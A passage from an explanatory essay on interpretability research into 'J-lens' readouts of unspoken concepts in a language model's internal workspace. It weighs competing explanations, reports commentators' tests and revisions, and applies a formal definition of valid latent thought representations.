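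Under this explanation, whether the answer needs the concept depends on how the preparation stops. If a separate mechanism detects "orange" and counteracts it, the concept has an effect inside the model. If "edly" just gets a much higher score, no such mechanism is necessary. Researchers could strengthen "orange" in small steps and track the probability that the model writes it. If the model counteracts the concept, the final layers should suppress it more as it gets stronger. If not, the concept's influence on the final scores should grow steadily.

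### Self-monitoring

On this account, unspoken concepts keep track of what the model is doing. If so, the lens should contain words about the model's own state, and those words should change when the state does. "Thinking" and "focused" appeared near the fruit, at earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to attention schema theory, which proposes that a system reporting on its experience is describing a simplified internal model of its own attention. But the words may just reflect the instruction to concentrate.

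Their role-play experiment is less open to that objection. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to speak as one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that opens the reply. They did not when it spoke as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model. None of the transcripts contained the word "disclaimer". The readout might still reflect the type of conversation rather than the model's own behaviour, since a disclaimer would be appropriate in a conversation with a fictional character.

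Self-monitoring explains the accompanying words better than it explains the orange, which isn't an assessment of anything. The orange would have a function only if some part of the model checked whether it was there. "Damn" and the failure words that appear after a prohibition could be evidence of such a check, but nobody has shown that they depend on the forbidden concept being present. Gurnee and colleagues write that explicit words about the model's own thinking are not the norm in the lens.

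### An artefact of the lens

A tool that looks for words a model might say will return such words whatever the model is doing. In the extreme case, the concepts would come from the measurement rather than the model, so the model's answer could not depend on them.

Butlin and colleagues raise a narrower version of this concern about the evidence that many parts of the network read J-lens vectors. The lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so one should expect it to find directions with large effects inside the network, even if those effects have little else in common. They still don't consider the findings trivial, because it was not predictable that directions selected this way would also respond to instructions and serve as steps in reasoning.

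Other methods mostly find the same content, which they should fail to do if it were an artefact of the J-lens. Held concepts also show up with Lindsey's concept vectors and in pictures generated from the copied tokens. For the sum with the intermediate steps 21 and 42, Gurnee and colleagues repeated their interventions with vectors built from differences between average activations. These worked at the same depths the J-lens had indicated, and Nanda thinks this rules out many ways the result could be spurious. An artefact also can't easily explain why the readout changes with the instruction, since the lens applies the same matrix to every prompt.

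The lens may still distort the form of what it finds. Gurnee and colleagues consider whether the workspace is made of words or only looks that way because their tool reads words. It might be verbal because a language model can act only by writing. They predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Pictures of a bicycle from the word "the" are compatible with this prediction.

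### The commentators' tests and Anthropic's revisions

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by Dehaene and Naccache, gives the reading least favourable to the surplus interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory that the J-space paper draws on, and they treat the silent sum as evidence of an internal workspace that doesn't depend on the immediate input and output. Their theory emphasises global availability, meaning that many processes could use a piece of information, whether or not any of them does. When "Spanish" appears in the lens during a simple continuation, it would then be information the model could use if a question required it, rather than surplus or part of the computation of the next word.

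Dehaene and Naccache corresponded with Lindsey in late May and early June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary marks the findings that came after their first draft. They had suggested that holding two concepts at once should cause interference if the workspace has limited room. The revised paper includes such a test, in which a silent sum appeared less often when the model also had to think about a concept. Dehaene and Naccache call the decline moderate and say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

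The interference bears on whether unspoken concepts are surplus. If holding a concept makes a silent calculation less likely to succeed, then a concept the text does not need might still affect other unspoken content, even when the model copies the sentence perfectly. However, the experiment compares prompts with one instruction to prompts with two, so the interference could come from handling the second instruction rather than from the concept itself.

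Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was high for a workspace, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. They suggested that many of the words might be facets of a single state of mind. The team later added the experiment with lists of unrelated words, and its results support this suggestion.

Another of their proposals concerns storage. People seem to need conscious access to link two events separated in time, but not to link events that overlap. Lindsey devised an equivalent test for Claude, using sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space makes the model worse at completing the sequence across longer gaps, but not when the two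 words are adjacent. If these results are confirmed, J-space content helps carry information to later tokens.

They had also asked for tests of whether the model monitors its own errors. Describing the revisions, they write that "damn" appears after the model fails to suppress a thought, but they don't mention Gurnee and colleagues' caveat that the instruction alone may produce the word.

The idea for the added experiments came from a theory of the brain before anyone had seen the results, which counts in their favour. But the theory's own proponents suggested them and Anthropic carried them out, so they are not independent replications. Dehaene and Naccache also warn against trusting self-reports too far. People often invent explanations for what they do, and earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done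 so.

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. The weakest is that some representations are accessible, meaning the model can report them and use them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, with specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong support for the weakest claim, including the model's response to instructions, but only suggestive evidence for a stream. If the representations were merely accessible, a held concept could be present without affecting anything else, whereas in a stream it would help determine which thoughts come next, even if the copied text stayed the same.

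### What a valid thought representation may leave out

A proposal from a neighbouring field offers a formal way to ask what a representation should contain. Some researchers build models that reason with vectors in place of written steps. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, define when such vectors are adequate substitutes for the text they replace. Let $x$ be the prompt, $u$ the text written so far, and $\mathbf{T}$ the vector that replaces $u$. The replacement must not change the probability of any continuation $v$:

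$$P(v \mid [x;u]) = P(v \mid [x;\mathbf{T}]).$$

Two prompts must also have the same representation if and only if they lead to the same distribution over outputs. A similar condition applies to completed outputs, which are compared by meaning.

Seddik and Fard prove that, for a finite set of inputs, a representation meets these conditions exactly when it has four properties in their strongest form. Causality means that the vector has the same effect on later text as the words it replaces. Separability means that outputs with different meanings have distinguishable representations. Stability means that the representation doesn't depend on the wording of an output and preserves the range of answers the model might give. Minimality, the property that bears most on held concepts, means that the representation $\mathbf{T}$ keeps as little of the input $X$ as the output $Y$ allows. It has the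 smallest $I(X;\mathbf{T})$ of all representations for which $I(\mathbf{T};Y)$ is at least $I_0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one variable reveals about another, and $I_0$ is the amount of information about the output that must be retained. In their example, a prompt contains a statement that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* around 1600, followed by the question of whether 13 is prime. The answer doesn't depend on the statement about *Hamlet*, so a minimal representation discards it.

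Seddik and Fard don't apply the definition to held concepts, so the following inference is not theirs. Suppose a prompt combines one of 50 sentences with one of 50 words to think about, both chosen at random, and the model always copies the sentence perfectly. A representation of both the sentence and the word contains $2\log_2 50 \approx 11.3$ bits about the prompt, but only 5.6 bits about the output. A representation of the sentence alone contains 5.6 bits about each, so minimality requires the model to drop the word, just as it drops *Hamlet*. If the held concept leaves the distribution over outputs unchanged, a valid representation can't include it.

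The condition is strict because it compares whole distributions. If an instruction to think about citrus fruits makes the model even slightly more likely to write "orange", the prompts are no longer equivalent and a valid representation has to distinguish them. Under this definition, whether a held concept is surplus or stored for later use also depends on which future text counts as output. If $Y$ includes the reply to a later question about what the model was thinking, the output contains all 11.3 bits, and a representation that preserves all the information about $Y$ must keep the word.

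A concept held in the middle layers also doesn't make a model's reasoning invalid in this sense. The definition applies to a vector that replaces text at the model's input, while the original prompt remains in place. The model could receive a vector with no trace of fruit and still represent an orange again in its later layers, because the prompt contains "citrus fruits". Surplus information isn't unusual. None of the six latent reasoning methods that Seddik and Fard tested has all four properties.

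Minimality also excludes concepts that the model does use. A prompt about the legs of the animal that spins webs and one about the legs of a scorpion both lead to the answer 8. If the model is equally confident in both answers, minimality requires the prompts to share a representation, so that representation can't specify the animal. "Spider" is then as dispensable as "orange", even though the model used it to work out the number of legs. The definition only covers what a finished representation must contain about the output. Replacing "spider" with "ant" tests which concepts the model used to reach that output.
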